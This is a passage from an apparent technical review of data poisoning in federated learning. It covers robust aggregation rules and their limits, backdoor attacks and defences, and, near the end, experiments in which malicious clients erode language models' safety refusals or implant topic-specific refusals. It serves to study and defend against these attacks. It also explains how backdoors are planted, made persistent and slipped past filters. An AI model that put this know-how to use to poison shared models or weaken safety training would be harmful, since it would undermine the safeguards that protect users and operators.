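Published research does not appear to identify any deployed federation that attackers have poisoned. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025) discuss cases from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles, drawing on incidents, academic research and industry reports, but they do not name an affected system in the abstract. Both Shejwalkar and colleagues and Xie and colleagues measured accuracy losses only in simulations on public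 datasets.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that deployed systems are safe. NIST notes that operators can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard performance measures, because the attack causes a large drop in them. A loss of a few percentage points is harder to notice, since the operator may have no unpoisoned model for comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

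Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack, FedSA, that can lower the shared model's accuracy by a preset amount, such as 10%. An operator who noticed such a loss would still have to rule out client drift, mislabelled data and missing clients before blaming an attacker.

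## Aggregation rules that limit bad updates

A server can limit the harm from a bad update without knowing what caused it. Robust aggregation rules do this by replacing FedAvg's average with a calculation that reduces the influence of outlying updates. Their main drawback is that they also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine client, so choosing better weights for the average would not be enough. The attacker who sent 10t − 9 in the earlier example could get the same result with any smaller nonzero weight by sending a larger update. A robust rule must therefore use the updates to decide how much each one counts.

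### How the rules work

Suppose n clients each send an update for a model with d weights, and at most f of the clients are Byzantine. The earlier example shows how the rules differ. In it, the nine honest clients send updates from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, and the attacker sends −19.

The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately. The server sorts the n values it received for that weight and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even. Here that is 0.95, halfway between 0.9 and 1.0. The server does not need to know f, but more than half of the clients must be honest.

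The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. The server drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. With f = 1, it drops −19 and 1.4, and the other eight values average 0.95. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the trimmed mean's error shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate. The median's error has an extra term that shrinks only when each client has more data, not when more clients join. However, the paper's result for the median needs weaker assumptions.

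Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances from that update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest total. In the example, which uses seven neighbours, the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest total at 0.44, while −19 has a total of about 2,772. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest totals. With m = n − f = 9, it returns 1.0, the average of the honest updates.

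Both versions assume that honest updates lie close together and need at least 2f + 3 clients. They also compute the distance between every pair of updates. A round of 50 clients has 1,225 pairs, but a round of 6,500 phones, as in Google's Japanese keyboard project, has 21 million. Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, although nobody had proved Multi-Krum robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

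The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With a single weight, it is the ordinary median, 0.95. With many weights, it usually differs from the coordinate-wise median because it depends on distances between whole updates. It has no exact formula, so the server approximates it by repeatedly averaging the updates, each time counting those far from the current estimate less. The geometric median also requires an honest majority.

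Norm bounding sets a maximum length τ for updates. The server multiplies any longer update r by τ/‖r‖, which shortens it to τ without changing its direction, and then averages as usual. With a limit of 2, the −19 becomes −2 and the average is 0.7. This takes little computation, and the server doesn't need to compare updates with each other. But a malicious client can still shift the average by up to τ/n, here 0.2, in every round it joins. The limit is also hard to choose. A limit of 30 would leave the −19 unchanged, while 0.5 would shorten every honest update too.

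Other rules check the updates against a small trusted dataset at the server. The server works out which way its data would move the model and rejects updates that point the other way. If its data would raise the weight, it rejects −19 and averages the other nine updates to get 1.0. These rules can work even when most clients are malicious, but only if the server has suitable data. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) point out in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that such data are not always available, and that server data resembling the clients' data can also raise privacy concerns.

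### Accuracy when nobody attacks

A robust rule changes the model in every round, even those without an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how much this degrades the model by training on CIFAR10 with 1,000 honest clients and non-IID data. The table combines their figures with the results for the ten updates. In the third column, d stands for one pass over the updates.

| Rule | Result for the ten updates | Work at the server grows with | Accuracy without attack |
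|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | d | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 0.7 | d | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | d × n log n | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | d × n² | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 0.95 | d × n² | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | d × n log n | 84.2% |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 | d × n² | 46.9% |

Krum loses almost 40 points because it uses one client's update per round and discards the rest. When clients' data differ, one client's update represents the others poorly. Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them weight by weight, reached 81.1%. A rule that keeps only the sign of each value and takes a majority vote reached 35.1%.

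Norm bounding did not reduce accuracy in this test, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that it protects large deployments as well as rules that need more computation. When 1% of clients were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point under the robust rules in most settings. This result is stronger than one against fixed attacks because the attackers knew which rule the server used and adjusted the length of their updates to get past it. However, norm bounding has no established theoretical guarantee, and Xie and colleagues' persistent attack did far more damage with a larger share of fake clients.

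### An honest hospital with unusual patients

The accuracy figures are averages over all test images, so they can hide a loss for a few clients. In the ten-client example, suppose the tenth client is an honest hospital that treats patients with a rare disease. Its records are correct and produce an update of −19. All ten hospitals have the same amount of data, so the correct average is now −1.

The server receives the same ten numbers as before, so every rule gives the same result. The median and trimmed mean return 0.95, and Multi-Krum returns 1.0. All three move the model away from what the hospital's patients need in every round in which the hospital's update is an outlier. Norm bounding returns 0.7, which leaves the hospital about a tenth of its proper influence. Under the median, the size of the disagreement makes no difference. If the hospital had sent 0.5 instead of −19, the result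 would still be 0.95.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, recognise that a server can hardly distinguish a Byzantine client from an honest outlier. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, before applying the aggregation rule. In the example, each of the nine ordinary updates becomes 1.0. The tenth becomes −1.27, because its nine nearest updates are itself and the eight from 0.6 to 1.3. The median of the mixed updates is 1.0, which is the right answer if the tenth client is an attacker and slightly worse than the unmixed median of 0.95 if it is the hospital.

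### Limits that apply to every rule

The aim of robust averaging is to get close to the average of the honest updates without knowing which ones are honest. *Fixing by Mixing* makes this precise. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average of the updates in S, and the sum is over those updates. The left side is the rule's squared error if S is the honest group. The right side is κ times the variance within that group, so a smaller κ means a more accurate rule. The condition must hold for every group because any of them might be the honest one.

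The median of the ten updates is 0.95. If the tenth client is an attacker, the honest updates average 1.0, and the median's squared error is only 0.04 times their variance. If instead the tenth client is honest and the one that sent 1.4 is malicious, the honest updates average −1.27. The squared error is then 4.9 and the variance is 39.4, a ratio of about 0.125.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues show that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is also 0.125 for ten clients and one attacker. On these updates, the median therefore does about as well as the definition can require, even though its answer has the wrong sign when the hospital is honest. The definition allows this large error because it measures errors relative to the spread of the honest updates, and the hospital makes that spread large. A proof that a rule is robust in this sense therefore does not show that it treats minority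 clients well.

The guarantees over all possible inputs are looser. For ten clients and one attacker, the proven upper limits on κ are 0.84 for the trimmed mean and 5.1 for both kinds of median. Bareilles and colleagues derived limits of 2.6 for Multi-Krum and 6.6 for Krum. These are all worst-case limits, so they do not rank the rules by typical performance.

Clients' differences also limit what training can achieve over many rounds. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe those differences with two numbers, G and B. They assume that, for any model,

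average of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L‖² over the honest clients ≤ G² + B²‖∇L‖²

where ∇Lᵢ is client i's gradient and ∇L is the average gradient of the honest clients. G covers the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model. In the example with severity scores, the two clinics' gradients there were −6.4 and +6.4, so G² would be at least 41. B describes how quickly the disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer.

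Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Even below that limit, the worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

where μ is the smallest curvature of the honest clients' combined loss. More rounds of training cannot remove this error.

The limit on Byzantine clients falls from the familiar half of all clients when B = 0 to a quarter when B² = 2. For example, with 20 clients, B² = 2, G² = 40 and μ = 1, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.83 if two clients are Byzantine, or below 5 if four are. Doubling the number of Byzantine clients therefore raises this lower bound sixfold. With five Byzantine clients, a quarter of the federation, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error.

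The proof uses the same ambiguity as the hospital example. A few clients send updates that favour a different model from the rest. The best model lies partway towards theirs only if those clients are honest rather than Byzantine. The server receives identical messages in both cases, so any model it chooses is wrong in at least one. For the ten updates, the right average could be 1.0 or −1.27, so any single answer misses one of them by at least 1.13.

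Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a model on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each of which held images of only one digit. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians. When attackers reversed the sign of their updates, all four combinations failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients. This split of the data is extreme, but the result shows that claims of tolerating up to half can be far too optimistic for non-IID data.

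### Choosing how many bad clients to expect

The trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum need a value for f, which the server's operator does not know and has to guess. Chen, Zhang and Huang studied the effects of a wrong guess. If the guess is too low, the error in the aggregate can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the client that sent 0.6 is also malicious and sends −19 instead. A trimmed mean with f = 1 removes only one of the two bad values and returns −1.5.

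Overestimating the number of bad clients also does harm, even if nobody attacks. If the server allows for f̂ bad clients and there are actually f, the best possible κ is f̂/(n − f − f̂), up to a constant factor. For ten honest clients, this expression is 0.11 if the server allows for one attacker and 0.67 if it allows for four. Random client selection makes the choice of f̂ harder because the number of attackers varies from round to round. Setting f̂ high enough for the rounds with the most attackers increases the error in all the others.

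### Robust rules in small hospital federations

Hospital federations are often too small for these rules. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets split by their real sources: four hospitals with heart patients, six regions with cancer patients and six centres with skin lesion images. Across 54,214 training runs, each hospital took a turn as the attacker.

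Four hospitals are too few for Krum or Multi-Krum, even with only one possible attacker. In that case, the trimmed mean drops two of the four values and averages the middle two, which makes it identical to the median. If two of the four hospitals could be attackers, none of the robust rules is valid. With six hospitals, Krum can handle one possible attacker but not two.

Differences in how much data each centre holds cause another problem. One centre held 53.4% of the skin images. If the server weights updates by the amount of data behind them, this centre has more than half the total weight, so its update always determines both the weighted median and the weighted geometric median. It therefore controls the model completely even if every centre is honest, and both weighted medians collapsed when Malkani made it the attacker. Without the weights, its update is only one of six equally weighted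 updates, despite the centre holding most of the data.

When a large hospital turns malicious, accuracy falls both because its attack does damage and because the federation loses its honest data. Malkani also measured the second effect separately by repeating the training without that hospital. When the largest skin centre attacked the unweighted robust rules, the missing data accounted for 7.5 to 10.4 points of the lost accuracy and the attack itself for 2.3 to 3.8. Under the rules that depended on the weights, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points. On the heart data, losing the largest hospital's records lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points, and the attack lowered it by at most another 2.6.

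The unweighted rules consistently gave less influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. On the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, which had 6% of the training patients. On the other two datasets, the larger institutions tended to lose influence. A hospital of any size can therefore lose influence because its patients are different. The attackers in Malkani's study used standard methods, some of which exploit knowledge of the honest updates, but did not design a new attack for each rule.

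### Training and filtering with server data

Several newer defences give the server more information than one round of updates contains. Their results are hard to rank because, as Raj P V and colleagues observe, studies use different datasets, splits and attacks. An important difference is whether the attackers know the defence and try to get past it.

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, gave the server 900 examples of its own. For a task with handwritten letters and digits, these were images of printed characters in a cursive font. For CIFAR10, they were photographs from another collection. The simulations had 450 and 1,000 clients respectively, and the server picked 20 in each round. It then proceeded as follows:

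1. It scored each client's update by how much the update would reduce the loss on the server's own examples, with a penalty for long updates.
2. It discarded the half with the lowest scores.
3. It took the geometric median of the rest and limited its length.
4. It trained the resulting model briefly on its own examples.

Half of the attackers reversed the sign of their updates, and the other half trained on wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on the more uneven of the two data splits, first with only the geometric median and length limit, then with the full method.

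| Attackers | Letters and digits, median only | Letters and digits, full method | CIFAR10, median only | CIFAR10, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 83.5% | 71.4% | 67.8% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 83.3% | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| 60% | 4.8% | 77.3% | 11.8% | 44.6% |

The method can withstand a malicious majority because the server's examples are a reference that attackers cannot outvote. A model trained only on those examples reached about 22% accuracy, so they could not have produced these results alone. Without server training, the filter lowered accuracy on letters and digits from 81.5% to 67.1% with 30% attackers, probably because it removed many honest updates.

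The attackers used fixed methods and did not try to pass the filter. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could look for updates that help the model on the server's examples but harm it elsewhere. For example, the server's CIFAR10 photographs included no frogs, which are one of the ten classes. An honest client with many frog pictures might also score poorly, and overall accuracy would not show how often this happened.

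### Reputation scores

A server that recognises its clients can also judge them by their past behaviour. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines three scores for each client. The first measures whether the client's update points the same way as its earlier ones, the second how far the update lies from the others in the round, and the third how regularly the client takes part and how steady its response times are. A client's reputation starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after acceptable behaviour and falls by 0.15 after suspicious behaviour. The server gives less weight to clients with low reputations and excludes those with the lowest.

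In simulations with 100 clients, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 92.2% when 5% of clients sent random noise and 85.1% when 30% did. The system did much worse against the A Little Is Enough attack, whose updates resemble honest ones. With 20% attackers, it scored 86.3 on handwritten digits but only 29.3 on CIFAR10 and 22.6 on photographs of house numbers. One table lists these scores as accuracy, and another lists them as a measure of how well the system detected attackers. Either way, the defence failed on both sets of photographs, and the model's loss on CIFAR10 rose from 1.49 to 3.85.

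Younesi and colleagues also tested attackers who behaved honestly 70% of the time, but none who tuned their updates to the three scores. Xie and colleagues' attack would probably get a good first score, because its fake clients push in the same direction in every round. The third score can add to the bias against clients with old phones or poor connections, and the approach is difficult to use with phones that the server cannot recognise.

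In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) have the server reduce a client's weight for several rounds if the client's reported training loss jumps or stops changing too early. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 84% with this defence and 41% without it, but the test had only five clients, one of them malicious. The attack consisted of false loss reports, which plain FedAvg does not use, so it is unclear why they would have hurt the undefended model. A malicious client that knew the defence could evade it by reporting a smoothly falling loss. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes stronger attackers, who know the whole system, work together and can lie about both their updates and their losses.

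### Simulated fleets of devices

Few tests of robust rules involve thousands of clients. In *Large-Scale Federated Learning for IoT Devices*, Atmoko, Setiawan and colleagues simulated fleets of 100 to 5,000 phones, sensors and gateways, of which 10 to 30% were malicious. Average accuracy under attack was 82.7% with Krum, 78.9% with the trimmed mean, 73.8% with the median and 65.0% with plain averaging. They recommend Krum as the default, but it was by far the worst rule in the table above.

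Their figures are weak support for that advice. For each robust rule, the reported success rate is identical for all four kinds of attack (always 76.0% for Krum), which is very unlikely if they measured each kind separately. The average success rate against plain averaging is 87.9% in one table, but the four rates in another table average about 78%. The attacks also did not adapt to the server's rule. The trimmed mean removed only 10% of the values at each end while up to 30% of the devices were malicious, so many runs had more attackers than it was set to handle.

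## Backdoors hidden in the shared model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the global model and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a model might read ordinary traffic signs correctly but read any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. The sticker is called the trigger, and the wrong answer is called the target. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a model that predicts the next word, so that it completed "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". An attacker could use the same method to promote a product.

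An attack on accuracy lowers the model's test scores, but a backdoor doesn't show up in them because the test data contain none of the yellow stickers that trigger it.

Researchers know the trigger in their own experiments, so they can measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target, excluding inputs whose correct answer is already the target. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, the rate is 90%. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the rate.

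### How a backdoor enters, fades or persists

Suppose ten clinics with equal amounts of data train a model that predicts a patient's stay in days as w + v × z, where z is 1 if the record contains a certain billing code and 0 otherwise. The model starts at w = 10 and v = 0. One clinic wants the model to predict stays 20 days longer for records with the code. In each round, it sends an honest update for w and +20 for v. The other nine have no records with the code, so their gradient for v is zero. Averaging therefore raises v by 2 per round, to 20 after ten rounds. Predictions for records without the code have not changed.

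The attacker could also do this in one round by sending +200. Researchers call this model replacement. The attacker scales up the update to offset the averaging. Norm bounding limits this attack because the scaled update has an unusually large norm.

If the malicious clinic then leaves, v stays at 20, because no honest clinic has data that would correct it. If some honest clinics instead use the code for patients with ordinary stays, and their updates together remove a tenth of v each round, v falls below 10 within seven rounds of the attacker leaving.

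In neural networks, each weight usually affects many predictions, so honest training disturbs a backdoor even if no honest client has seen the trigger. *Beyond Traditional Threats*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, describes this as dilution, which lowers the backdoor's success rate until the attack fails. Attackers therefore look for weights that honest training rarely changes or inputs that it rarely includes.

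### Attacks under less favourable conditions

Chen and colleagues, who criticised attacks that depend on taking part at particular times, also built a test framework, TFLlib, to find out how well backdoors work when clients take part at random and differ from one another. They simulated 100 clients, of which the server picked ten at random in each round, and made 1 to 10% of the clients malicious. They tested six attacks:

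- **Model replacement** scales up the malicious update.
- **DBA** splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on.
- **CerP** coordinates several clients so that each update looks harmless on its own.
- **EdgeCase** uses rare natural inputs instead of an added trigger.
- **Neurotoxin** confines the backdoor to weights that honest clients barely change.
- **A3FL** keeps adjusting the trigger to suit the current global model.

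The data were images (CIFAR10 and FEMNIST), text (IMDB film reviews and AG News articles) and tables (the Purchase100 shopping records and Texas100 hospital records). Only the DBA, EdgeCase, Neurotoxin and model replacement attacks ran on text and tables. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for text and tables.

Chen and colleagues averaged the success rate over the last 10% of rounds and reported its standard deviation over those rounds. Two attacks could both succeed 90% of the time in the final round, but one that held that rate in every round would average 90% with a standard deviation of 0, while one that alternated between 90% and 10% would average 50% with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

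In the idealised setting, where clients had similar data, equal devices and reliable connections, several attacks had success rates close to 100% on many datasets. In the practical setting, where clients varied, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. Several attacks remained effective on CIFAR10, IMDB and AG News. On Texas100, EdgeCase kept working, while the other three attacks did much worse. On Purchase100, DBA reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker.

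Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimate the risk, but their comparison supports only the narrower claim that differences between clients make backdoors less reliable. The two settings, as they define them, differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, but cover the same range of shares of malicious clients. The comparison therefore does not measure how much earlier studies raised their risk estimates by assuming much larger shares of attackers.

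The practical setting also still favours attackers, because a single malicious client among 100 takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds, far more often than a phone training Gboard's English model could. The server used plain averaging with no defence, so a protected system might resist the attacks better. The published results cover only backdoors. TFLlib can also run untargeted attacks, but Chen and colleagues left out those results because they were incomplete.

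### Triggers that last

Dao and colleagues built BackFed to compare backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. Their main tests used CIFAR10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and FEMNIST with 3,550 clients, 30 per round. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients and poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples. The attack began after the model had learned its ordinary task and lasted 300 rounds, followed by another 300 rounds of honest training.

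The table gives results under plain averaging. "Success" is the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and "lifespan" is the number of later rounds in which the rate stayed above 50%. IBA trains a small neural network to generate the trigger.

| Trigger | CIFAR10 success | CIFAR10 lifespan | FEMNIST success | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch of pixels | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
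| Patch split among clients (DBA) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare natural inputs (EdgeCase) | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Patch fitted to the model (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Generated trigger (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

Dao and colleagues argue that backdoors based on rare inputs generally last longer than those based on a fixed patch. A model has to memorise a link between the patch and the target, and honest training on correctly labelled data gradually erases that link. Rare inputs have natural features that ordinary data seldom contradict. The FEMNIST figures fit this explanation. The CIFAR10 figures don't test it well, because the EdgeCase attack barely reached 50%, so its lifespan counts as zero.

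DBA did badly because it relies on the server picking the malicious clients in the same round. With random selection, the pieces of the trigger arrive in different rounds and do not reinforce one another.

Poisoning accounts for only part of IBA's 100% success rate. On CIFAR10, its triggers already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. No filter on updates can remove that part of the weakness, because it was present in the honestly trained model.

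Dao and colleagues also found errors in the code behind published attacks. A3FL's official code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Neurotoxin's code used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it. *BackFed*'s later abstract says such bugs inflated the results of several attacks.

Backdoors lasted longer in language models. Dao and colleagues used model replacement on a next-word model trained on Reddit comments from 83,293 users, and on a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative. Both attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, and still did 200 rounds after the attackers stopped. Accuracy on tweets dipped by just over three points when the attack began and then recovered, so an operator would have had only a brief warning.

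### How the server's settings affect a backdoor

A server can multiply the average update by a number, called the server learning rate, before adding it to the global model. At a rate of 0.1, the malicious clinic raises v by 0.2 per round instead of 2. Honest updates also become ten times smaller, so after the attacker leaves, v takes 69 rounds to halve instead of seven. Dao and colleagues observed the same trade-off on CIFAR10, where lower rates delayed the backdoor but made it last longer. They recommended a middle value of 0.4 to 0.6.

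A later version of the paper recommends a low server learning rate and a large pool of clients instead. The clinic example suggests that the pool matters more against a long attack. If the malicious clinic sends +20 in every round and honest updates remove a tenth of v, v levels off at 20 whatever the rate, which only affects how quickly v gets there. If a larger pool means the clinic takes part in only one round in ten, v averages 2.

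A larger pool reduces that frequency if the attacker has a fixed number of clients, but not if the attacker can register fake clients in proportion to the pool. A low rate is useful mainly if the attack is short or the operator expects to discover it, and it also slows ordinary learning.

### What the main defences miss

Dao and colleagues tested defences against attackers who took part whenever the server happened to pick them. They also tested some defences against a fixed patch with model replacement, in which each attacker sent one scaled-up update. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR10 over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Lower is better for the operator.

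| Defence | Fixed patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA | Scaled-up update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% | – |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% | – |
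| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% | – |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.0% |

**Clipping with noise.** Clipping, another name for norm bounding, stopped the scaled-up updates completely. It did little against repeated attacks, whose updates have ordinary lengths and build up the backdoor gradually. Some defences therefore also add random noise to the global model to weaken what remains of the backdoor, but the noise affects useful weights too. In the clinic example, noise of about one day in each weight would leave a 20-day backdoor almost intact and make every ordinary prediction wrong by about a day.

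**Clustering of updates.** DeepSight and FLAME group similar updates and reject those that do not fit. They can miss a backdoor because most of the attacker's training examples are ordinary, so the malicious update looks much like an honest one. Against the fixed patch on CIFAR10, FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and about 96% of the updates it rejected in those rounds came from honest clients. Rejecting honest updates gives the attacker a larger share of the average. If one of ten updates is malicious and the filter removes four honest ones, the attacker's share rises from a tenth to a sixth. This may be why FLAME did worse than no defence.

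The results vary with the data. On FEMNIST, DeepSight caught 94% of the malicious updates with a fixed patch, 57% of those with rare inputs and 31% of IBA's. Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR10, catching more than 80% of malicious updates, but the researchers gave it the exact number to find in each round. With the same information on FEMNIST, it caught 26% of the fixed-patch updates and 2% of those with rare inputs.

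Another detector, BackdoorIndicator, tests for backdoors by giving the model an extra task built from unusual data. It caught most malicious updates on CIFAR10, but in rounds with no attacker it flagged 99% of honest updates. All these filters also need to read each client's update, which some cryptographic protocols prevent by design (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*).

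**Checks after training.** A server can instead try to repair the finished model. Fine-pruning, for example, removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the rest. This can miss a backdoor that uses the same neurons as the ordinary task. It also requires clean data, which Dao and colleagues assumed the server did not have. Even a server with clean data probably lacks examples of the rare inputs an attacker has chosen.

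The robust learning rate, which reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction, has the best results against several attacks in the table. But when Dao and colleagues used it to train a model from scratch with no attacker, accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging. The fixed-patch attack also had a low average success rate against it, but succeeded every time in one round.

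The comparison between aggregation rules may not be quite fair. Dao and colleagues set the server learning rate to 0.1 for the defences that use one, so some rules may have moved the model faster than others. Under the trimmed mean, the fixed patch succeeded more often than under plain averaging but lasted 20 rounds instead of 263, and a higher server learning rate would produce this pattern.

A deadline for returning updates may need fewer resources than other defences. The abstract of *BackFed* reports that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training time that a server's time limit could exclude them. IBA is an example, because its malicious clients keep training their trigger until it works well enough. The limit would also exclude honest clients with slow devices.

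### Damage to the safety training of language models

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. Organisations that adapt a large language model together through federated learning can weaken these refusals. This change needs no trigger because it affects harmful requests in general. As with a backdoor, ordinary quality tests may not reveal it.

Clients in these experiments use a method called LoRA to train a small set of added weights, leaving the original model unchanged. They send only the added weights to the server. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) simulated ten clients with 500 examples each. Seven trained on ordinary chatbot conversations and three on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The malicious clients could take such examples from public safety datasets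 or have another language model write them. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with a newer model. The table shows the share of responses to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe. The results shown for both studies use the same sources of honest and malicious data.

| | Ye and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Tao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
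|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Three of ten malicious, plain averaging | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Best existing defence | 27.9% (Krum) | 20.6% (Multi-Krum) |
| Best new defence | 84.2% | 77.1% |

In Tao and colleagues' study, two malicious clients were enough to reduce the score from 75.8% to 20.8%. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the model's helpfulness score fell only from 4.19 to 4.14 out of 10, so users with ordinary questions would probably not have noticed.

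According to Ye and colleagues, the older defences failed because malicious updates resemble honest ones. Honest clients teach the model to answer questions directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer harmful questions the same way. When the researchers compared the directions of the updates, the malicious ones did not form a separate group. Krum also gave no weight to two honest clients.

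The design also put the older defences at a disadvantage. Krum cannot tolerate even one attacker in a round of three clients. With three malicious clients among ten, the attackers form a majority in about 18% of rounds. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 50 and 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, and the attack still worked. Neither team tested a malicious share below 20%. A share that high is conceivable if a few institutions train a model together, but the results are weak evidence about a federation of millions of phones.

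#### Retraining and filtering

In Ye and colleagues' remedy, the server leaves the updates alone and repairs the model afterwards by training it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, including both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. With the honest and malicious data in the table, the safety score rose from 26.0% to 44.2% using examples from an existing dataset, 84.2% using examples from another language model and 72.9% using examples from the damaged model itself. Examples from the other model left helpfulness about the same, while those from the damaged model reduced it from 4.14 to 3.73.

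*PEFT-as-an-Attack!*, a 2024 study of the same problem, found a larger drawback to safety retraining. The retraining cut the success rate of harmful requests to below 10% but significantly lowered accuracy on the task the clients were training the model to do. A general helpfulness score may not show such a loss. Retraining on general refusals might also leave a backdoor in place if the model complies only when a secret trigger is present. Ye and colleagues did not test this case.

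Tao and colleagues instead try to recognise malicious clients during training. Beforehand, the server simulates training on honest and harmful data and uses the resulting updates to train a simple classifier. The classifier uses the changes to the added weights in the model's first layer to estimate the probability that they came from a malicious client. The server then counts updates from suspicious clients less, or skips the round if nearly all the clients look malicious.

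The classifier worked even when half the clients were malicious, with a safety score of 75.4%. It can separate malicious from benign updates, even though Ye and colleagues found that they look alike, because it was trained on labelled examples of both. The older defences only compare updates with one another.

The labelled examples and the clients' data came from different parts of the same four datasets, so the test does not show how well the classifier recognises an unfamiliar kind of harmful data. The classifier also needs retraining for each new language model, and all clients must start their added weights from the same random numbers.

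The classifier becomes less accurate as the global model changes. The best version avoids this by having each client train a second set of added weights, separate from the global model and used only for detection. This raised the reported graphics memory use from about 21 to 41 gigabytes. The method also relies on clients to train the second set on the same data as the first. A malicious client could train it on harmless conversations instead, and the experiments did not include such an attacker.

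#### Selective refusals and honest clients

Malicious clients can also make a model refuse too often. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes clients that train on refusals about a chosen subject, such as a political party or a profession. Honest clients in the experiment had 500 examples each, 3% of them for safety training. The shared model refused to discuss the subject more often as the share of malicious clients grew. This attack is closer to a backdoor, because the subject acts as the trigger and the model can behave normally on other subjects. But when 20% of clients were malicious, general helpfulness and safety also began to decline, partly because fewer clients were contributing useful examples.

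A drop in safety does not prove that anyone attacked the model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), a study of non-federated training, found that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after training on harmless data, such as mathematics problems and code. In federated training with no malicious clients, Tao and colleagues' model scored 75.8% for safety after training on one collection of chatbot conversations and 53.8% after training on another.

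## What model updates reveal about private data

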